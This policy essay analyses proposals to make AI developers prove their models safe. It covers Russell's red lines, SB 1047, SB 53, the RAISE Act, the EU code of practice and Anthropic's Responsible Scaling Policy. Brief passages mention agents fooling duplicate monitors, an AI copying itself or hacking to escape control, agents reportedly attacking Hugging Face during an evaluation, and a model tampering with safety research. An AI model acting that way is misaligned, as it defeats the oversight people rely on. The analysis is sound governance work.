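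Other lines are harder to define or prove. A programming agent needs network access to be useful, and a break-in can use the same commands as an authorised security test. Russell and his co-authors concede that advice on weapons of mass destruction is difficult to define, because what helps a user depends on what they already know. Defamation law also differs between countries.

### What could get a licence today

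If regulators applied Russell's red lines literally, they would have to withdraw every general-purpose chatbot. In his 2023 testimony, Russell recounted how ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment case against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. Models make such mistakes less often now, but no developer can prove that its model will never make another. The leading agents would also fail the rule against breaking into computer systems, given the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

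Many specialised systems could pass. Russell's example of useful AI that needs no general intelligence is software that predicts the shapes of proteins, work that won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Such a program does not write about real people or operate other computers, so a developer could rule out most of the forbidden acts based on how it works.

The defamation rule would therefore ban a simple chatbot that cannot copy itself or hack anything. It would be better to require proof in advance only for acts that could lead to a catastrophe, and to deal with defamation through fines and lawsuits. Russell and his co-authors allow for this, saying that the choice between prevention and later penalties could depend on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

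### The objection that this is a ban

The best short statement of the objection came from a reader of *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post that makes nearly the same proposal as Russell. The post argues that AI companies should have to show that their models are safe, instead of outside testers having to show that they are dangerous. Its reasons are that the possible harm is much larger than the benefit of having AI a few years sooner, that tests may miss the danger, and that companies have more money and expertise than their auditors.

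A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Reframing the burden of proof* replied that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. The reader argued that the policy would make sense if people knew that some kinds of model were safe and wanted developers to show that theirs was one of them. Without that knowledge, the policy, taken literally, would ban all AI development.

The reader expected a looser interpretation to have little to do with safety. A company might send a government office 6,000 pages of "proof", which would mainly favour companies with compliance departments. Or it might prove something narrow, such as that its model will never print a racial slur.

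*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) broadens the first point, arguing that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. A government that insists on a guarantee would therefore have to stop people from using AI models directly and allow them only a restricted service. The companies running the service would keep full access, which would give them a great deal of power.

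This is a strong argument against requiring proof that nobody can misuse a model. It is weaker against Russell's rule on self-replication, which concerns what the system itself does rather than how people use it.

The racial slur example is also unfair to Russell's list. An AI trying to escape human control would probably need to copy itself or break into other computers, so a proof that it will do neither is worth having. But Russell says his requirements are necessary but not sufficient for safety. In the 2026 interview, he described an AI starting a nuclear war by persuading Americans and Chinese to hate and fear each other. None of the nine red lines that he and his colleagues discussed in 2025 forbids that kind of persuasion.

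Even perfect proofs of compliance do not remove the risk from acts missing from the list of red lines. If a system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 70% of that risk comes from acts on the list, perfect compliance still leaves a 3% chance. Russell told Handelsblatt that regulation is effective only if compliance is bound to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that for human extinction the acceptable level is presumably zero. By that test, his red lines are not yet effective regulation.

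### Whose problem it is

When companies say they cannot comply, Russell replies that this "is not the human race's problem". He argues that they chose a technology that nobody can make high-confidence statements about, so they should bear the consequences.

This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, but it does not show that the rule differs from a ban. If no company can meet the requirement, general AI is illegal for now. But Russell told Handelsblatt that the 2025 superintelligence statement was meant to set a condition that developers must meet first, not to call for a ban.

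Unlike the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill, Russell's rule would let a company sell a safe design if it found one, which would give companies a reason to look. Russell expects his red lines to push companies into research on predictable and controllable AI even before anyone can prove a whole system safe.

However, a refusal would also hurt patients who might have benefited from a better medical AI and who, unlike the developer, did not choose the technology. A regulator should count their loss, even if it owes the developer nothing.

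Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion worried that strict rules would stop a responsible company and let a less responsible one build general AI first. A rule that binds every company in a country would partly address that worry. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell says that investors would fire a chief executive who held back alone, and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did. Foreign competitors would remain a problem because a national rule would not bind them. Russell says countries agreed to ban CFCs because the damage threatened all of them, but CFCs, unlike general AI, had substitutes.

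### Lowering the standard of proof

The other reply is that "proof" does not have to mean certainty. One commenter on the LessWrong post preferred "burden of evidence", and expected that, in practice, a company would report that it had spent a certain amount trying to make its model misbehave and found no problems. California's SB 1047 was a later attempt to create a legal duty of this general kind.

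A lower standard would let companies release models, but the evidence that they are safe might be very weak. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. A service that handles a billion conversations a day could still fail up to 300,000 times daily. Showing that it would fail no more than once a day on average would take about three billion tests without a failure. These figures also assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Some failures may be tolerable if the result is a defamatory sentence, but even one would be unacceptable if the model did something that people cannot undo.

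Developers could instead write safety cases, which combine test results with other evidence. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer typically prepares the safety case before a major decision and an independent party reviews it. Safety cases can include arguments that do not depend on the model's good behaviour, like the one about two terabytes. But *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that companies are unlikely to produce arguments strong enough to justify high confidence, and reports that no company's safety framework came close.

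The standard could sensibly vary with the harm. Nuclear regulators, whom Russell offers as a model, accept some risk but require operators to show that the expected time before serious damage to the reactor core exceeds a set minimum. If Russell insisted on zero risk for general AI, no evidence could ever be enough, and his conditional ban would become permanent. A very low limit on risk would be more useful, provided that someone could estimate the risk at all.

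### What other regulators can measure

Russell often says he wants governments to require of AI only what they already require of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. *Affirmative safety* (2024) likewise notes that manufacturers bear the burden of proof in high-risk industries with mature risk management. The comparison is weakest on risk management, which is not mature in AI.

Aircraft engineers identify hazards, such as a nose that pitches down without a command, and set limits on how often each may occur. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) quotes one such limit, that a failure must be "not anticipated to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type". Engineers must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. They can test the parts separately and use physics to predict how they will behave together.

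Nuclear engineers use a similar method, called fault tree analysis, to work out which combinations of failures would damage the core and how likely each is. Suppose two cooling pipes each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But if both pipes came from the same factory, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that a shared defect breaks both, the chance of losing both is about 100 times higher. Russell likes this kind of proof because a regulator can find an assumption, such as independence, and challenge it.

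An AI company might similarly claim that a break-in would succeed only if two monitoring systems both missed it. If both monitors are versions of the same model, an agent that fools one will probably fool the other. A regulator could spot that weakness, but it would have no reliable estimate of how likely either monitor is to fail against an agent more capable than any before it.

Medicines are the best precedent for approving something without a theory of how it works. Doctors rely on general anaesthetics although nobody fully understands their mechanism. A regulator can approve such a drug because trials measure how many patients improve and how many are harmed. Russell acknowledges that this also depends on assumptions, such as that results from adults apply to children.

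| Product | What the regulator can measure | Why the result applies after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | How often parts fail, and what loads they survive | Known physics, and a limited range of flying conditions |
| Nuclear plants | Failure rates of components, and the combinations that damage the core | The operator runs the design that the regulator assessed |
| Medicines | Benefits and side effects in trial patients | Later patients get the same drug and resemble those in the trial |
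| General AI | How often a model fails particular tests | Often unclear, because uses are open-ended and the model may recognise a test |

Tests can justify approving a product without a theory of why it behaves as it does, provided that failures are common enough to measure, the test conditions resemble real use, and people can withdraw the product before it does too much damage. A regulator could license AI for many specific jobs on that basis, but not a general AI that might escape human control, because the failure it most needs to rule out may never occur in a test and may be irreversible. To license a general AI of that kind, the regulator would need either a theory of its behavior or containment that works even if the system misbehaves.

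Some supporters of licensing disagree about which regulator to copy. A commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof* thought the FDA had often kept safe and effective medicines from patients, and preferred aviation as a model. Aviation has a better reputation, but it took a long time to earn it. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the United States did not certify aircraft until the late 1920s, after many fatal crashes. Giving AI developers the same freedom to learn from accidents would defeat the purpose of Russell's proposal.

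### When a company should need the licence

In his statements to the Senate, Russell proposed that companies should have to prove a system is safe before they release or sell it. That rule suits medicines, which can't hurt the public while they are in the manufacturer's laboratory. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

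A joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, including Russell and Bengio, would cover more of the danger by requiring developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators during training as well as before deployment (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). Earlier approval is safer, but the regulator would have less evidence about what the finished model can do.

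A licence can also create false confidence. *The AI regulator's toolbox* warns that regulators may become overconfident and that companies may use their licensed status to sell harmful products that the licence does not cover, as has happened in financial services. The danger is considerable with red lines, because customers may take "licensed" to mean "safe" when the company has proved only that its system will avoid a few specific acts.

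Governments have not yet agreed on what those acts should be. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked them to coordinate on enforceable limits. That December, 76 experts from 16 countries met to identify unacceptable risks, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

Russell has said that the head of one AI company privately expects governments to act only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell used the phrase in the title of a Guardian column in June 2026. Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the executive thought this the best case, because the alternative was something larger and irreversible. Russell also told Gilman that the White House had begun talking to the major laboratories about a system like the FDA's. He thought such talks would have been unthinkable six months earlier.

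## A legal duty to certify safety: California's SB 1047 and what followed

Russell wants developers to prove to a regulator that their systems are safe. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have let developers certify their own models instead. Legislators rewrote it several times, partly because critics said no honest developer could sign the certificate. Both houses passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

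A hypothetical company illustrates what each version of the bill would have allowed. In months of thorough testing, its latest model refused every request for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but nobody at the company can explain why it refuses or show that it always will. The company wants to release this model and train a larger one, and both are large enough for the bill to cover.

### The positive safety determination

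As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any others likely to perform about as well. The cluster of 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would take almost four months to perform that many operations.

Before training such a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone to kill large numbers of people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and helping to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included causing that much damage autonomously, through conduct that would be criminal in a person, and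 posing other threats of similar severity. A model also failed the test if it came close to having such a capability or would gain one if experts retrained it or removed its safeguards.

A developer that made the determination would send a certificate, signed under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The office would not have to approve it, and the developer would then be exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

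A developer that could not certify a model could still train it if the developer had strong security, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. It could not start training if an "unreasonable risk" remained. After training, it would test the model and could certify it then. If it still could not certify the model, it could release it with reasonable safeguards, again unless an unreasonable risk remained.

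The invented company could not have certified its larger model in advance, because tests of a smaller model cannot rule out abilities that a larger one might gain. The bill offered a shortcut only for models that would perform worse than another model that was already certified or plainly harmless. The company could still have trained the larger model without a certificate.

The company probably could not have certified the tested model either, even with a better explanation of the model's good behaviour, because the certificate concerned what a model can do. A model that refuses to describe how to make a nerve agent may still be able to. The company would have needed evidence that experts who removed the refusals got nothing dangerous from the model. Without that evidence, it could still have released the model as long as its safeguards left no unreasonable risk.

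### The limited duty exemption

By 5 June, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) now called the certificate a "limited duty exemption" and made it easier to get. A developer had to "provide reasonable assurance" that a model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, which the bill said did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The bill gave no percentage. A developer that was 95% sure might honestly give such an assurance, though it could hardly exclude the possibility of being wrong.

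Under the new version, a developer that made an honest mistake in claiming the exemption before training would still be in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it had met the other duties. The bill also now applied only to models that used more than $100 million in computing at market prices, so that it would not cover small companies as computing became cheaper.

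None of this changed the result for the invented company. It could train the larger model and release the tested one, but probably without the exemption.

### Whether an honest developer could sign

The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) and other opponents, many of them free-market groups, wrote to the legislature that month, saying the exemption would make developers "guarantee", before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. They were wrong, because the exemption was optional and the text expressly did not require certainty.

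The California Chamber of Commerce made a better argument, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill called for the determination before training, but a developer cannot test a model until it has been trained. The Chamber called this a "catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether. It was right that hardly anyone could honestly certify a new frontier model in advance, but that did not rule out training, because a developer could train without the exemption and apply for it afterwards.

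Y Combinator, which funds startups, claimed that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so a wrong prediction made in good faith would not be a crime. He added that developers would not need a licence and that the large laboratories had already promised to do safety testing.

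Wiener overstated his case on another point. He wrote that the state could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe then occurred. The June text also let the state's Attorney General seek financial penalties when no catastrophe had occurred.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) accepted that perjury requires wilful conduct, but still thought the certificates would frighten people. Developers without an exemption would have had to file one every year, estimating the harm their model might do and the risk that their precautions would fail. The firm predicted that company officers would have to decide which risks to mention, and that their lawyers would tell them to mention everything. It also complained that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by what it did not mean. The point about lawyers is persuasive, because the state would learn very little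 from a certificate that lists every conceivable disaster.

A more serious flaw was that the exemption favoured confident companies. If two companies had identical test results, the one with the more optimistic executive could sign in good faith and escape most of the duties, while the more cautious one took them all on. The bill limited this by making a determination invalid if it did not take into account dangers that other developers or official testers had already identified. But a danger nobody had yet identified would probably not have disqualified the more optimistic company.

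On 18 June, the Assembly committee proposed abolishing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have the same duties. In its analysis, the committee called it confusing to assess a model before it exists. It also argued that a bill that treats very large models as inherently risky should not exempt some of them entirely.

### Anthropic's letter on enforcement before harm

The bill still required safety protocols good enough to give reasonable assurance. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee to object, saying it would support the bill only with substantial amendments. Its main complaint was that the state could penalise a company for an inadequate protocol before anyone had been hurt ("pre-harm enforcement").

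Anthropic thought that such enforcement suited mature industries, where people know what works. In AI safety, it said, best practices were still a subject of original research, and the state might be wrong about them. As an example, the company said its leaders had spent months on its own safety policy, yet the first attempt to apply it to a product had revealed many ambiguities.

Anthropic proposed that companies should have to publish a safety protocol but be free to decide its contents. Before any harm, the state could act if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm. Anthropic accepted that a laptop maker should not be liable for a terrorist's plans, but it thought AI developers were different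 because they can train a model to refuse.

This would have removed the need to define a safe model in advance, and it would have relied on companies fearing lawsuits. Anthropic wrote that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril", but other people would bear most of the peril, and no company could pay for the largest catastrophes.

Wiener accepted many of the amendments. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The company still worried about mandatory audits and court orders issued before any harm had occurred. It also thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. In 2026 its chief executive came to support government power to block models.

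### Reasonable care

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that both houses passed in late August required developers to take safety measures before training a model, but not to certify that it was safe. They had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with sensitive details removed. The protocol had to set out precautions that would meet the developer's duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The critical harms covered were much the same as those in the February bill.

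After training, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The developer could not release the model, or use it for anything except training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. In earlier versions, developers were to "refrain" from releasing such models, which the Assembly committee noted arguably required them only to try their best.

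Until 2027 the bill would have covered two groups of models:

- models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of more than $100 million
- models made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million

A state agency could then change the numbers of operations but not the dollar amounts.

The August version also moved the burden of proof to the Attorney General. Under the earlier versions, a developer that wanted the exemption had to establish that its model was harmless. Under the August version, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the developer had broken its duties, probably by showing that this was more likely than not. The court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously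 the developer had investigated the risks, none of which required anyone to explain why a model behaves well.

The invented company could therefore have trained its larger model. It could also have released the tested one if its precautions matched the best in the industry and its testers had found no easy way around the refusals. Publishing the weights would have been much harder to defend, because anyone could then retrain the model. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI guidance suggesting that 50 to 100 examples were enough to begin changing a model's behaviour. The original developer would have remained responsible for cheap modifications like these.

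Fines were fairly small. A first violation could cost up to 10% of the price of the computing used for training, or $10 million for a $100 million model, and later ones up to 30%. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained that these fines applied only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A court could intervene earlier, for example by ordering a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability before continuing to distribute a model.

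Critics raised the old objection against the new wording. A coalition including the technology trade association CCIA (2024) asked whether it could ever be reasonable to go ahead if a developer could not "totally eliminate" the possibility that someone would use its model to cause critical harm. Some members of Congress thought that the science of testing was not ready. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, replied to them in *Setting the Record Straight* that society should not wait for perfect information about a risk before reducing it, and that the bill required only reasonable care. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), supporters also pointed out that the standard echoed existing law.

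The supporters were right about the law, because reasonable care has never meant removing all risk. Under a well-known American test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant should have taken a precaution if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that releasing a model brings a one in 10,000 chance of a $500 million cyberattack. The expected loss is $50,000, so a court using this test would require only precautions that cost less than that. For the $100 trillion pandemic in Dean Ball's example, the same probability gives an expected loss of $10 billion, and cancelling the release might be the only reasonable precaution.

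Without a reliable figure for that probability, a court would probably have compared the developer with others, and if none of them could explain their models either, failing to understand a model would have looked like normal practice. The reasonable care standard would have let companies keep working without a safe design because courts would have judged their effort as well as the result.

### The veto

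Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate, not because developers would be unable to comply (Newsom, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He thought focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was making critical decisions or working in a high-risk setting, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

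Newsom's point about small models was fair, and it applies to any compute threshold, but the rest of his argument was weaker. The bill used computing power only to decide which developers had duties, and those developers then had to assess the actual risks of their models. Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", according to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*, but nobody had a direct measure of catastrophic risk to use instead of computing power.

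Senator Scott Wiener said in a statement that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that relied on disclosure. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Despite his earlier objection, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

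These large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do if they could. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Lying about catastrophic risk is illegal, and developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

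SB 53 does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The hypothetical company could train its larger model and release the tested one after describing its tests and its reasons for going ahead. Having a weak framework would not break the law, but misleading the public or ignoring its own framework would.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the final version of SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced the prohibition with disclosure duties modelled on SB 53. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and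 $3 million for later ones. The act is due to take effect in January 2027, when the invented company could release its model in New York on much the same terms as in California.

### The EU code's risk acceptance criteria

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of these. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must still comply in another way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

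A company that signs the code's safety chapter must set risk acceptance criteria, which define in advance how much risk it will accept. For each systemic risk, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, it normally defines a series of tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It then explains what would make the risk at each tier acceptable and adds a safety margin.

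The company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by these criteria. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may have to restrict the model or take it off the market. The invented company could meet its criteria with test results and a wide enough margin, without explaining why its model refuses. It would have to justify both to the EU's AI Office, which can ask for more evidence.

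| Law | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | A court, if the state sues | An unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53 | The company | The company's own framework |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The company | The company's own framework |
| EU AI Act and code | The company, subject to review by the AI Office | Failure to meet the company's criteria, or an order from the Commission |

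### The cost of letting companies set the limit

Officials can enforce SB 53 now, without knowing what a safe general AI would look like, because they only need to compare what a company did with what it said it would do. The law also fills a gap that Anthropic pointed out in August 2024, which was that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety protocols or test results. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 turns the industry's voluntary commitments into law so that all companies compete on equal terms.

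The drawback is that the law is strictest with the companies that promise most. Suppose one company's framework accepts a one in a million chance of catastrophe and another's accepts one in 1,000. The first company breaks the law if it releases a model with an estimated risk of one in 100,000, while the second can lawfully release a model ten times as dangerous. Each company therefore has a reason to set a loose limit, or to describe its limit so vaguely that nobody could prove a violation. The EU code guards against this better because the AI Office can challenge a company's criteria, but the office has no agreed level of acceptable risk to compare them with.

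In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic also warned that if transparency were the only requirement, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives too, such as greater liability for catastrophes. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which has no such liability rule, and praised it for using disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic may have thought a weak law was better than none, but its earlier criticism applies to SB 53.

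Disclosure also doesn't give officials the power to act on what they learn. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a national copy of SB 53 would not give the federal government the legal authority it would need to respond quickly if such reports revealed an imminent catastrophe. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than the framework allows, the company could lawfully raise the limit and release it.

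## Company promises to pause if safeguards fall short

The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires began as voluntary promises. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy when its best model was Claude 2, and promised to stop making its models more capable whenever its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement for the British government, calls this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

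Anthropic calls such promises if-then commitments. Before any of its models has a dangerous ability, the developer names the ability and the safeguards it requires. If a model reaches the ability before the safeguards are ready, the developer pauses until they are. A company can impose this sequencing rule on itself without anyone having to describe a safe general AI. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can accept the rule because it restricts the developer little until the ability appears.

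### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set its most developed threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had to test a model thoroughly once it was notably more capable than the last one tested. One trigger was an improvement equivalent to using four times as much training compute, and another was six months of accumulated refinements. The testers used versions without safety training, since a user might get around that training and a thief could remove it. They had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold. If they could not, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic's own chief executive and another of its officers decided whether the evidence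 was sufficient.

For a model over the threshold, Anthropic had to show that determined attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help from it consistently. Anthropic also had to protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, though not from a government that specifically targeted the company. It expected 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security.

If these protections weren't ready, Anthropic could use a quicker substitute that was equally safe, such as blocking answers on the subject. If it couldn't do that, it had to withdraw the model from customers or, if security was the weakness, delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security was good enough.

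Anthropic switched on these protections for the relevant models in May 2025, without being sure that any model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports that the promise led it to develop better filters for dangerous content, at a reasonable cost. This is good evidence that if-then commitments can work. But it was a favourable case, because filters and secure servers protect against people who want to misuse a model, and Anthropic did not have to show that the model itself would behave well.

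### The promise of 2023 and the promise of 2026

Anthropic's original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic defined the level its models had reached and the next one up, and promised to define each later level before training models at the level below it. It also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

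Anthropic also tried to leave a margin for error. Its tests were supposed to raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) at which a model would become dangerous, and it would repeat them at every fourfold increase. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests were supposed to raise an alarm at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, but the next test would come at 396, before the model reached 600. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it could not predict capabilities well enough to know whether the margin was there.

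In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state's reckless AI development being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic's board could also amend the policy.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in February 2026 and made the duty to delay depend largely on competitors. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called this version the policy's most significant update yet.

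| | 2023 version | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever the required safeguards are not ready | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched |
| What ends the delay | The safeguards are in place | A strong safety case, matching the competitors, or losing the lead |
| Whether competitors' risks can justify going ahead | Only in an extreme emergency | Yes, if Anthropic explains its reasoning and its board and oversight trust approve |

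The new duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If AI normally improved ninefold in a year, measured in effective compute, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in the same time. Anthropic admitted in July that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If Cotra was right that Anthropic has already crossed it, the duties could apply now. But Anthropic would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that would soon build one was being careful.

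Neither condition covers a close race against careless companies, when a pause would be hardest and might matter most. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also included an assurance that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the choice to Anthropic. Version 3 removes the duty to delay when Anthropic is unsure about its competitors, whereas in 2025 doubt about a model's abilities triggered stronger safeguards. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had weakened its safety pledge, which is a fair description of the change to the duty to pause.

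### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

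The company also said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In another update that February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

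Ambiguous results are a weak reason for dropping a duty to pause, because the 2025 policy already treated uncertain cases as dangerous. Anthropic's stronger point is that such results had not persuaded governments or other companies to act, and that one company might be unable to reach the later safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody can currently protect model weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

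Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and openly rewrote the promise. The NIH had kept its EK3 requirement while no approved EK3 bacteria existed. But unlike Anthropic, which could restrict only its own work, the NIH could restrict every scientist who took its grants.

### What Anthropic recommends for everyone

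Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is greatest for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model should make a strong argument for three things:

- No user or thief, even with the backing of a powerful state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with the model.
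- No insider, including the chief executive, could use it for that purpose.
- The model has no dangerous goals, or is for some other reason unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

The company adds that a model this capable might have done much of the safety research itself and tampered with the results, so the standard of proof should be very high. It thinks outside bodies should decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. This is close to Stuart Russell's licensing proposal, except that developers would have to provide a strong argument rather than a proof.

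Anthropic's own plans are more modest than the burden of proof it in effect recommends for everyone, which it does not promise to meet. It will keep detailed records of its AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour, run ambitious security projects, examine its models for bad tendencies, and publish risk reports, which at least one outside expert will review. It expects to lead the industry but says it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

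### Why a worried company builds AI anyway

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it was "generally not possible" to give affirmative evidence that a model is safe. In 2026 it still could not specify in advance which safeguards would make more advanced systems safe. Yet it builds some of the most capable models in the world. Amodei describes this as a middle way. He argues that building AI too fast would be reckless, but that if careful people refused to build it, the world would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would get it first.

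Amodei's positive argument is the "race to the top". He means that a successful company can show that responsible practices are affordable, and that competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes other companies to copy them. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done this.

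There is some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies introduced similar filters for biological weapons. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators soon after Anthropic did.

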